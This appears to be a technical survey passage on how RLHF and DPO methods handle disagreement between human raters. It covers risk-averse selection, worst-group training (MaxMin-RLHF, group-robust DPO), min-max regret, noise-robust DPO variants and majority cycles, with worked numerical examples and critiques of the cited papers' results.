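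The basic rule picks the candidate with the highest entropic value. The second rule adds a risk cap, which removes candidates whose risk premium, the mean minus the entropic value, exceeds a limit. If no candidates are left, it considers the whole pool again. At γ = 0.1, the premiums in the three-response example are 1.00 for A and 0.11 for B and C, so a cap of 0.5 would exclude A. The third rule, a tie-break, picks the candidate with the lowest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is within a small margin of the best. At γ = 0.02, A's entropic value is 6.20 and B's is 6.18, so the basic rule picks A, but the tie-break picks B with the researchers' margin of 0.25.

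In a blind test on prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, five people rated each response from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement.

| Selection rule | Mean rating | Standard deviation between raters | Mean rating on the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DARC, basic rule | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
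| DARC, risk cap | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC, tie-break | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

Across all prompts, the tie-break raised the mean from 7.56 to 8.08. The last column is a CVaR at 10% over prompts, not people. The paper averages the raters' scores for each prompt first, so the rise from 6.10 to 7.60 shows that the weakest answers improved, but not whether the least satisfied raters did better.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Other analyses in the paper put the improvement on the most contested fifth of prompts at 0.35 and 1.04 points, compared with 0.72 here. (The paper also reports the mean minus 1.99 standard deviations as a combined score, but two of the values for this group of prompts, 7.00 and 7.34, should be 6.71 and 7.05 by that formula.)

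### Disagreement or reward-model error

DARC is meant to work where developers don't have several human ratings for every candidate. A language model rewords each candidate several times without changing its meaning, a reward model scores every version, and DARC uses the spread of those scores as a proxy for the spread of human opinion. The human test evidently used this proxy too, because the paper later gives the same overall results, 8.08 and 7.62, for selection based on rewording.

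Scores that change with the wording show that the reward model is unreliable, which is different from people having different standards, though the two are somewhat related. Zou and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.65 between the proxy and the standard deviation of human ratings, which falls to 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and response length. Of the 100 prompts the proxy marked as most contested, 64 were also among the 100 with the most human disagreement, compared with the 20 expected by chance.

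Some of the mismatches are large. A riddle about overtaking the runner in second place had a proxy value of 3.2, although the raters agreed completely on the answer. A probability problem had a proxy value of zero and a human standard deviation of 1.6, because the response broke off before the final result and raters differed on how much that mattered. Removing flattery, padding and rigid formatting from responses, in addition to the ordinary rewording, raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.67. On prompts that the researchers chose to expose such weaknesses, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.57.

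Predicting human disagreement directly from text is also difficult. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 on three datasets, two of which cover offensive and toxic text. The models could detect that people disagreed but couldn't distinguish moderate from strong disagreement.

The 0.72-point rise in DARC's mean rating must come from cases in which the response the reward model scored highest wasn't the one people rated highest on average. If best-of-K had selected by true mean rating, it would already have picked the response with the highest mean, and adding a penalty could only have lowered the mean or left it unchanged.

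Several other results fit this explanation. On MT-Bench, the reward model gave the responses selected by DARC's tie-break slightly lower scores on average than those selected by best-of-K, but people rated them higher. Methods that guard only against reward-model error also achieved part of the gain. One of them, which adds a bonus for responses to which the language model assigns high probability, reached a mean of 7.95 and a CVaR of 7.29 on the contested prompts. That is nearly half of DARC's improvement in the mean and four-fifths of its improvement in CVaR. When Zou and colleagues started from a language model trained with a form of DPO that allows for wrong labels, DARC no longer raised the overall mean (8.17 before, 8.15 after), though it still reduced the standard deviation from 0.69 to 0.58. With another noise-tolerant form of DPO, however, the mean rose from 7.80 to 8.03.

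In the paper's favour, the gain grew steadily with human disagreement, from 0.13 points on the least contested fifth of prompts to 1.04 on the most contested. But a faulty response can also divide raters. In one example, best-of-K answered a simple question about matrices at great length and received ratings from 3 to 8, while DARC's shorter answer received only 7s and 8s. In another, the best-of-K response gave lyrics for a verse that, according to the raters, doesn't exist. These improvements didn't require anyone to give up an answer they preferred for someone else's sake.

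A third example does involve such a trade. The prompt asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. Best-of-K's answer was a forceful argument that the agency is unconstitutional, and raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC's answer described the agency's legal basis and acknowledged the debate, and the same raters gave it 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. At γ = 1, the entropic values of these ratings are 2.5 and 6.9. The rater who gave the first answer a 9 rated DARC's answer 2 points lower, and the one who gave it a 1 rated DARC's answer 7 points higher.

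Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting enough human ratings to estimate each candidate's mean accurately, then comparing selection by the mean with selection by the entropic value. Any remaining benefit to dissatisfied raters would come from handling disagreement, and the trade-off would be the fall in the mean rating.

### Risks that don't come from raters

Many methods with similar formulas measure spread across a policy's responses rather than across people. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective from Chaudhary and colleagues that maximises CVaR over a policy's possible responses to a prompt. This discourages a policy that usually answers well but sometimes very badly. It does not guard against response A, because a policy that always gives A always receives the same pooled reward. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026)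 likewise controls the whole distribution of harm over a policy's responses instead of its average, and reports less harmful answers with competitive helpfulness.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises differences between a response's scores on separate criteria. It combines up to 17 scores with a soft minimum, roughly the mean minus a variance penalty, so that a correct answer can't make up for a dangerous omission. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, it scored 0.254, against 0.207 for an earlier method of combining rewards. If the scores came from different people instead, the same formula would penalise disagreement between those people. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) cites other risk-averse methods, including versions of DPO and of game-based training.

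Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of spread and divides by them instead of subtracting:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ · (a · s₁ + b · s₂))

Here s₁ is the standard deviation between several learned estimates of an action's value, s₂ is the standard deviation between raters, and λ, a and b set the strength of the discount. Singha tested the method with three simulated raters on grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares, and on simulated robots, but not on language models. Some squares were traps worth 4 points, while the intended goal was worth 10. Over the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, visits to traps fell by 93.6%, from 4,290 to 274. The mean reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, but a mean so far below the goal's reward suggests that it rarely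 reached the goal either.

Division also makes the result depend on where the scale starts. With a discount of 0.1 per point of standard deviation, A scores 4.4 and B scores 5.4 in the three-response example. Subtracting 8 from every rating makes both means negative, so dividing by a larger number raises a score towards zero. A then scores −1.1 and B scores −1.6, so the divisive response wins. Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point, so developers would have to choose one before using this formula.

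### What the penalty does to different people

Even with human ratings, a large spread can come from individuals rating inconsistently rather than from disagreement between people. Suppose each person rates a response at 10 on 60% of occasions and at 1 on the rest, depending on mood. The ratings have the same distribution as A's, so the entropic value at γ = 0.1 is again 5.40, although no group does worse than any other. If developers asked everyone several times and averaged each person's ratings before applying the formula, the value would rise to 6.4, while A's would stay at 5.40. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that this correction could matter.

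Comparisons are even less informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who may pay little attention or favour one response by default. It proves that almost any set of rewards can explain the same choices if attention and default tendencies are free to vary, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model would identify the right rewards.

A penalty for uncertainty about the mean rating should work differently from a penalty for disagreement. Zou and colleagues also justify subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation on statistical grounds, because a few ratings give a less reliable estimate of the mean when they vary widely. For this purpose, the multiple should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so it would be ten times smaller with 500 raters than with five. But a penalty meant to protect people who dislike a response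 shouldn't shrink as raters are added. A developer who uses one fixed multiple for both purposes will be too cautious about responses with many ratings or will protect dissatisfied people too little.

Another objection is that risk aversion leads to bland answers. Penalising the standard deviation does have this effect, as the example of the response that delighted 40% of people showed, and DARC's tie-break has it to a limited extent. Suppose everyone rates one response at 6, and a second response gets the same ratings except that a tenth of people rate it at 10. At γ = 1, their entropic values are 6.0 and 6.1. The difference is smaller than the margin of 0.25, so the tie-break picks the first response, even though nobody prefers it. The tie-break can never reduce the entropic value by more than the margin, but the people who would have rated the other response at 10 can lose much more.

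The entropic value and CVaR avoid this mistake, but they can still reject a distinctive answer because a few people dislike it. At γ = 1 on a ten-point scale, if one person in a hundred rates a response at 0, its entropic value can't exceed 4.6, so it would lose to a response that everyone rates at 5. At γ = 0.1, if that person rates a response at 0 and everyone else rates it at 10, its value is still 9.8. Developers' choice of γ therefore determines how close a small minority comes to having a veto, and a high γ also rewards raters who exaggerate their dislike.

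These objectives can be used without identifying the dissatisfied people, which helps when demographic labels are missing or explain little of the disagreement, as in the rater studies. But the objectives treat a low rating the same way whether it comes from someone the answer would harm, someone who misread it or someone who objects to an accurate statement. Measuring spread one prompt at a time also can't show who is repeatedly dissatisfied. If a fifth of people dislike the answer to every prompt, the entropic values are the same whether the same people or different people dislike it each time. To tell these cases apart, developers need to link ratings across prompts or assign raters to groups.

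## Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group objectives divide raters into groups and score a policy by its average result in the group where that average is lowest. In the three-response example, the best policy by this standard gives A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters of the time. Each group's average rating is then 6.25. Giving A more often would lower group 2's average, and giving B more often would lower group 1's. The population's mean is also 6.25, compared with 6.4 for always giving A and 6.2 for always giving B.

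*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to preference training. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which holds that a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members.

### What pooled training costs a distinctive group

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a lower bound on what a group loses when developers pool everyone's comparisons. They score policies with the usual RLHF objective, using the group's own reward. The loss is the score of the group's best policy minus the score of the pooled policy.

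The proof has three steps. First, the pooled reward reproduces the population's average choice probabilities. A group counts in that average only in proportion to its share w, so the average differs from the group's own probabilities. Second, choice probabilities change gradually with the reward, so different probabilities imply different rewards. Third, different rewards have different best policies, so the pooled policy is strictly worse for the group. The guaranteed loss is larger if the group is smaller, if its preferences are more unusual, or if the KL penalty is weaker.

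The theorem assumes a fixed number of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and unlimited data. The group in question must also be the one that differs most from some other group. The assumption that the pooled reward exactly matches the average choice probabilities is strong, because no set of scores can do this in the three-response example.

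No single policy could meet the standard in the paper's impossibility result when groups disagree. In the example, the best policy for group 1 always gives A, which that group rates 10, and the best policy for group 2 always gives B, which that group rates 8. The worst-group mix falls short of these ratings by 3.75 points for group 1 and 1.75 for group 2. So the theorem shows that pooling harms distinctive groups, but not that maximising the minimum is the right remedy.

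To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences and trained a single reward model on their combined choices. The table shows how often that model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Ratio of the groups in training | Larger group | Smaller group | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
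| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the smaller group occurs by the time the larger group is twice its size. At 10:1, the reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin flip, because it follows the larger group where the two disagree. A developer who tested the model on the same mix of raters would hardly notice, since the weighted average accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

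### The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm

The algorithm first finds the groups by expectation-maximisation. It starts with several reward models and alternates between two steps. In the first step, it assigns each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together. In the second, it retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it. With 60 simulated raters, 30 from each of two groups, all the assignments were correct after four rounds.

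This requires several comparisons from each rater. Suppose members of one group choose the longer response 70% of the time and members of the other 30%. A single comparison would place a rater in the right group 70% of the time, and the majority of 11 comparisons would do so 92% of the time.

The algorithm then trains the policy to maximise

minimum over groups of (average of that group's reward over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

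At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, then makes an ordinary RLHF update using only the reward of the group with the lowest average. In the three-response example, the uniform starting policy gives group 1 an average of 6.33 and group 2 an average of 5.33, so the first updates use group 2's reward and make A less likely. When group 1 becomes the worse-off group, the updates make A more likely again. With small enough steps, the policy ends up close to the mix of 25% A and 75% B.

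Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences in turn.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled reward, 1:1 data | Pooled reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, larger group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
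| First pair, smaller group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair, larger group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair, smaller group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair, larger group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, smaller group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher for the smaller groups than pooled training on 10:1 data, with no apparent loss for the larger groups. But the paper describes the data for its clustering step as evenly split between the groups, so pooled training on 1:1 data is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the smaller groups gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. GPT-4 was both rater and judge, so the test doesn't show whether people with these preferences would agree.

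A smaller experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated 80% majority wanted positive reviews, and a 20% minority wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. However, the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could satisfy both groups. The experiment shows that pooled training can miss an easy compromise, which is a different problem from choosing between two responses when each group prefers a different one.

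### When the worst-off group is small

The algorithm learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, show that this works poorly for small groups. When they repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes, the minority had to make up about 20% of raters before its results came close to the majority's. Maximizing the lowest group reward offers little protection if the estimate of that reward is unreliable.

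Their remedy is a reward model with a shared layer followed by a separate output for each group. Everyone's comparisons train the shared layer, which can learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own comparisons determine how its output uses that layer. In their analysis, the error in a small group's reward then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just as the group's part of it grows.

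They compared the two approaches on film reviews and school maths problems, using formulas in place of human raters. In the film task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted them mainly positive but also short. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred detailed step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

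| Minority's share of the data | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Policies trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths, so both methods achieved much less than the possible gain. Sharing helped in every film setting but only in the maths settings where the minority made up 10% of the data or less. This is probably because a shared layer pulls the minority's reward towards the majority's, which helps when the minority has very few comparisons but hurts when it has enough of its own and the groups want nearly opposite things. The maths scores for MaxMin-RLHF fall and rise again as the minority grows,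 so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Another successor, *APPA* (2026), objects that MaxMin-RLHF ignores every group but one at each step. APPA gives every group some weight in each update to try to improve both the average and the worst result. It is designed for settings where groups don't want to pool their raw data.

### Reweighting groups inside DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the worst-group idea to DPO. They train the policy to minimise the average DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This is equivalent to a game in which the policy tries to lower a weighted sum of the groups' losses while an opponent chooses weights to raise it.

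Training alternates between the two players. For a comparison from group g, the algorithm first updates the group's weight:

new weight = old weight · exp(s · (N / N_g) · loss)

Here s is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, then takes a DPO step on the comparison, multiplied by the group's weight and by N / N_g. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore get more influence, and the factor N / N_g stops large groups from dominating because they supply more data. The researchers prove that the average of the policies from all steps approaches the optimum when only the last layer of the model is trained. (They call the method GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. According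 to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), that algorithm has a structural limitation of its own when people's rewards follow different distributions.)

The method adds a description of the group to each prompt, so the policy can answer different groups differently. In the three-response example, it could give A to group 1 and B to group 2, with no conflict to resolve. Reweighting would then matter only if one group's preferences were harder to learn.

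Without the group labels, the method can end up far from the worst-group mix. Suppose people always pick the response they rate higher and each group compares all three pairs equally often. The two groups' losses are then equal when B scores 0.76 above A and A scores 0.76 above C. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives B more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves group 1 with an average rating of 5 instead of 6.25. A group's DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts the group's choices, so equal losses don't imply that the groups are equally happy with the responses.

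Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They trained with identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed score gap so the gap can't keep growing. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting lowered the loss on the worst-performing country, improved its accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. Weights rose most for the two countries on which the model was least accurate at the start. The data represent real differences in opinion between countries, but no rater made these comparisons, and choosing the most popular answer removes all disagreement within each country.

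In simulations with two groups of different sizes, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size gave part of the benefit of adaptive weights. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect, while adaptive weights still helped. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive weighting offers little advantage if groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

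### Groups need comparable scales

An algorithm must compare rewards across groups to identify the worst-off group. If group 1 used only the lower half of the rating scale, its ratings for A, B and C would be 5, 2.5 and 2. Group 1 would then look worse off than it is, and the worst-group mix would contain about 58% A instead of 25%. Group 2's average rating would drop from 6.25 to 3.95, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

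Reward models trained on comparisons make this problem worse, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each group's scores. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that if one group's reward is lower than everyone else's for every response, that group largely determines the policy. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, for example by setting each group's lowest score to zero.

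A common alternative is to measure each group against its own best policy. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from that policy minus the average reward it actually gets. Under min-max regret, we choose the policy that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores has no effect, because the constant cancels. In the example, if p is the share of A, group 1's regret is 5 · (1 − p) and group 2's is 7 · p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when p is 5/12, or about 42%.

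The table shows how the choice of scale changes the mix. The last two columns always use the original ratings.

| Rule and scale | Share of A | Group 1's average | Group 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, original ratings | 25% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Max-min, group 1's ratings halved | 58% | 7.89 | 3.95 |
| Max-min, 5 points added to group 2's ratings | 67% | 8.33 | 3.33 |
| Max-min, each group's worst response set to 0 | 50% | 7.50 | 4.50 |
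| Max-min, each group's worst set to 0 and best to 1 | 45% | 7.27 | 4.82 |
| Min-max regret, original ratings | 42% | 7.08 | 5.08 |
| Min-max regret, group 1's ratings halved | 26% | 6.32 | 6.16 |

Min-max regret doesn't depend on the level of each group's scores, but it still depends on their units. Halving group 1's ratings helps that group under max-min, because it looks worse off, and hurts it under min-max regret, because its losses look smaller. When the scores come from comparisons, their units depend on how consistently raters choose the response they prefer, so a group whose raters pay less attention has smaller score gaps. Careless rating could therefore help or harm a group, depending on which rule the developer uses. Rescaling every group's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on both levels and units, but the result then depends on which candidates are in the pool.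 Without C, the share of A would be 50% instead of 45%.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts min-max regret to DPO. Its method first trains one policy for each type of rater. The clustering is softer than in MaxMin-RLHF, so a rater can belong 70% to one type and 30% to another, and their comparisons count towards each type's policy in those proportions. The method then trains a single policy on everyone's comparisons, repeatedly giving more weight to the types with the highest regret. It can also use choices among three responses.

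They tested it on 1,500 simulated users who answered survey questions according to the distribution of opinion in one of four countries.

| Country | Share of users | Regret, ordinary DPO | Regret, min-max method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 30% | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| Pakistan | 35% | 0 | 0 |

The method nearly halved the worst regret. The worst-off group under ordinary DPO was the second largest, so a group's size does not reliably predict how well pooled training serves it. However, the regrets depend on how good the four specialised policies are, and these had only a small advantage over ordinary DPO. The best specialised policy predicted Britain's choices with 71.0% accuracy, against 68.1% for ordinary DPO, but did slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. On a second dataset, with artificial personalities, the worst regret fell from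 4.14 to 3.44.

Wang and colleagues found a way to reach a worst-group policy without further reinforcement learning. They start from a separate policy for each group and prove that the best single policy has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · …

where the exponents λ are group weights that add up to 1. Only the weights remain to be found, and this requires sampling responses but no retraining. The paper reports results as good as or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF at a much lower computing cost. To make the groups comparable, it subtracts from each reward a constant that depends on the group's own policy. When β is small, this is almost the same as min-max regret, and in the example at β = 0.1 it also gives 42% A.

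A small error in estimating the weights in this formula can undo the protection the method is meant to provide. At β = 0.1, if the weights equal the population shares of 60% and 40%, A's share is 88%. Lowering group 1's weight from 60% to 58% reduces A's share to about 40%.

### Methods that guard against bad or unrepresentative data

Several variants of DPO are also called robust but have different aims. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists noisy labels and differences between raters as separate problems with separate remedies. Confusing the two can harm minorities, because a dissenting vote looks the same as a mistaken one.

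Some methods assume that a known fraction of labels were flipped by accident. Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains the policy to be less certain than the labels, for example by giving the labeled winner an 80% probability of being preferred instead of 100%. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the loss so that random flips cancel out on average, which recovers the scores that clean labels would have produced.

Other methods guard against a shift in preferences between the training data and the eventual users. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025) note that preferences vary between regions and demographic groups and change over time. Their distributionally robust objective uses the same kind of imaginary adversary as the entropic value, but this adversary reweights comparisons instead of people's ratings.

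The table shows what these approaches do with a 60–40 vote for A over B when there are no other candidates. Each policy starts with equal probabilities for A and B.

| Method | Fitted gap between A and B | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.41 | 98% |
| cDPO, assuming 20% of labels are flipped | 0.24 | 92% |
| rDPO, assuming 20% of labels are flipped | 0.69 | 99.9% |
| Shift-robust, vote for A between 55% and 65% | 0.20 | 88% |
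| Worst-group DPO without group labels | 0 | 50% |

rDPO treats a third of the minority's votes as mistakes and widens the gap. If the developer assumed that 40% of labels were flipped, it would treat the whole minority as noise and the gap would grow without limit. cDPO and the shift-robust method narrow the gap, which happens to leave B a larger share, but neither aims to serve the people who prefer it. A shift-robust method also has the opposite weakness to rDPO. Its adversary gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, and these include accidental flips as well as sincere minority votes.

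*TPO* (2026) presents a more recent distributionally robust method with several levels, with the stated aim of reducing disparities for underrepresented groups. Whether such a method reduces them depends on which shifts its adversary can make. If the adversary can change each comparison's weight only slightly, a small group gains little protection.

Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, try to represent uncertainty and disagreement together. They convert each rater's verdict into a range of values and combine the ranges into a consensus strength between 0 and 1, which they use in a loss of the same form as cDPO's. A strength of 0.6, for example, trains the policy towards a slight preference. The paper says that this preserves minority views, but one step can suppress them. That step estimates a consensus by giving less weight to raters who are far from the current estimate, and none to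 those beyond a cut-off. If three of four raters give the same verdict, the cut-off is zero and the fourth rater has no influence on the estimate. A later step includes every rater again, but weights each one by how closely they agree with that consensus.

Pan et al. tested the method on the human judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For contested comparisons, their measure gives higher scores to predictions close to 50%. The measure detects overconfidence but doesn't show whether anyone in the minority gets a response they like.

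### Unknown and overlapping groups

Worst-group training protects only the groups that a developer defines. Suppose a developer divides the population in the example by a trait unrelated to taste, so that each half contains the same 60–40 mix of the two real groups. Both halves rate A at 6.4 and B at 6.2 on average. Training on the worst-group objective therefore produces A every time, and group 2 gets no protection.

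Imperfect labels can still work. If group 1 makes up 80% of the people with one label and 40% of those with the other, the objective again selects 25% A. In this example, this happens whenever group 1's share is above 58% under one label and below 58% under the other. But as the labels become less informative, the difference between the average ratings of people with each label shrinks and becomes harder to measure.

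Suitable labels are often unavailable. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference data rarely include demographic details as rich as those in PRISM. It uses PRISM's real raters to make the training data representative of a population, not to protect the worst-off group. In the example, a representative sample would still draw 60% of its members from group 1. Demographic labels also explained only a small part of the disagreement in the rater studies, so a policy could satisfy women and men equally well on average while failing many people of both sexes.

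Clustering avoids the need for labels, but a developer has to decide how many clusters to use. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into separate types. They also warn that expectation-maximisation is sensitive to its starting point. If there are too few clusters, a small group gets merged with a larger one, and their shared reward is again a pooled reward. If there are too many, each has little data, and the lowest score is likely to belong to a cluster whose reward is badly estimated.

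The tests of worst-group training described above all use simulated raters or comparisons constructed from surveys. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) recommends keeping groups' preferences separate during reward learning, but leaves tests on production data and in deployment to future work.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) studied the problem of scarce data using labels from real raters, who were PRISM participants from Africa aged 18 to 24. The researchers used 500 of this group's labelled examples to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations. The classifier predicted which response the group would prefer in each of about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset, and the researchers trained models on these predictions. In seven of eight set-ups, these models wrote responses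 more similar to those the group had preferred than did models trained on all of the group's own labels. This suggests that developers can make much more use of a small group's data. But the study measured text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the new responses. It also trained models for one group alone, so it didn't test a compromise between groups.

### Costs to the majority and incentives to exaggerate

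The worst-group objective does not depend on how many people are in each group. In the example, moving from A to the 25–75 mix makes group 1 members lose 3.75 points each and group 2 members gain 5.25 points each, and the population's mean falls by only 0.15. If group 2 were 1% of the population, the same mix would still maximize the objective, but 99 people would lose 3.75 points for every person who gained 5.25, and the mean would fall from 9.91 to 6.25.

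Some people would accept worse results for the majority when the minority faces serious harm, but this is harder to defend for differences in taste. Ramesh and colleagues suggest optimising a mixture of the worst-group and average results, with a parameter that sets the balance. They leave open how to choose this parameter, which determines how much the majority may lose for the minority's benefit.

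The objectives also average over prompts within each group, so a policy can give a group harmful answers to a few important questions and offset them with slightly better answers to many trivial ones. Developers could define the worst case over combinations of group and topic, but this would leave even less data for each combination.

Because a group's influence doesn't depend on its size, a small group with extreme views can have a large effect. If group 2 rated everything 10 points lower, it would be the worse-off group under every policy, and the optimal policy would always choose its favourite, B. People can produce the same effect by misreporting. If group 2 reports ratings of 5 for B and 4 for C instead of its true ratings of 8 and 7, the optimal policy always chooses B, and group 2's true average rises from 6.25 to 8. Under min-max regret, groups gain by exaggerating instead. If group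 1 doubles all its ratings, A's share rises from 42% to 59%.

A few organised raters could also exploit clustering by always choosing responses that favour a product or a political position, so that they form a cluster of their own. In pooled training, their influence would be roughly proportional to their number, but a worst-group objective could give them as much weight as everyone else combined. Developers could require a minimum cluster size or exclude some preferences from protection, but they would then have to decide which minorities are legitimate.

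*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a method for reducing the incentive to misreport. As the name indicates, it takes a median of separately fitted reward estimates, which limits what raters can gain by making their own estimates more extreme. But when there are only two groups, a median of individual raters' estimates follows the larger one. In the example, it would adopt group 1's ratings and choose A, so group 2 would lose its protection even if all its members were honest.

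## Optimising pairwise votes directly

Another family of methods trains the policy to produce responses that win head-to-head votes. These methods use ordinary anonymous comparisons and don't assign each response a single score. Unlike worst-group training, they don't need groups of raters or a common scale for raters' scores.

### Majority cycles

Some patterns of votes can't be turned into scores at all. Suppose three groups rank three responses to a prompt.

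| Group | Share of population | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | X, then Y, then Z |
| 2 | 35% | Y, then Z, then X |
| 3 | 25% | Z, then X, then Y |

X beats Y by 65 to 35, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. A reward model that matched all three majorities would have to score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible.

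The usual fit ranks the three responses by their Borda scores, which are 0.525 for X, 0.55 for Y and 0.425 for Z, so it puts Y first even though 65% of people prefer X to Y. If the three responses start out equally likely, RLHF at β = 0.1 produces Y 65% of the time, X 33% and Z 2%.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, for randomly drawn preferences, the probability of a majority cycle among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The guarantee is weak for small pools. In one case in the proof, the lower bound on this probability reaches 50% only at about 6,400 responses. A cycle also matters little if some other response beats everything in it. The proof doesn't show how often real raters' majorities form cycles among the best responses.

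### The maximal lottery

One way to deal with a cycle is to choose a mix of responses instead of a single winner. The majority margin of response a over response b is

M(a, b) = P(a chosen over b) − P(b chosen over a)

A 65–35 vote is a margin of 0.30. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p for which the average margin against every response b is zero or more:

Σ p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ 0, summed over all responses a

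No other mix can then beat it on average. A lottery always ties with itself, so its margin must be exactly zero against each response that it contains. In the cycle, this gives three equations:

- against X: 0.20 · p(Z) − 0.30 · p(Y) = 0
- against Y: 0.30 · p(X) − 0.50 · p(Z) = 0
- against Z: 0.50 · p(Y) − 0.20 · p(X) = 0

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z. The lottery gives the lowest probability to Y, which the pooled reward ranks first.

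These probabilities depend on the margins and not directly on the sizes of the groups. Group 2 is larger than group 3, but its favourite appears 20% of the time and group 3's appears 30% of the time. A policy that chose each group's favourite in proportion to the group's share of the population would have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

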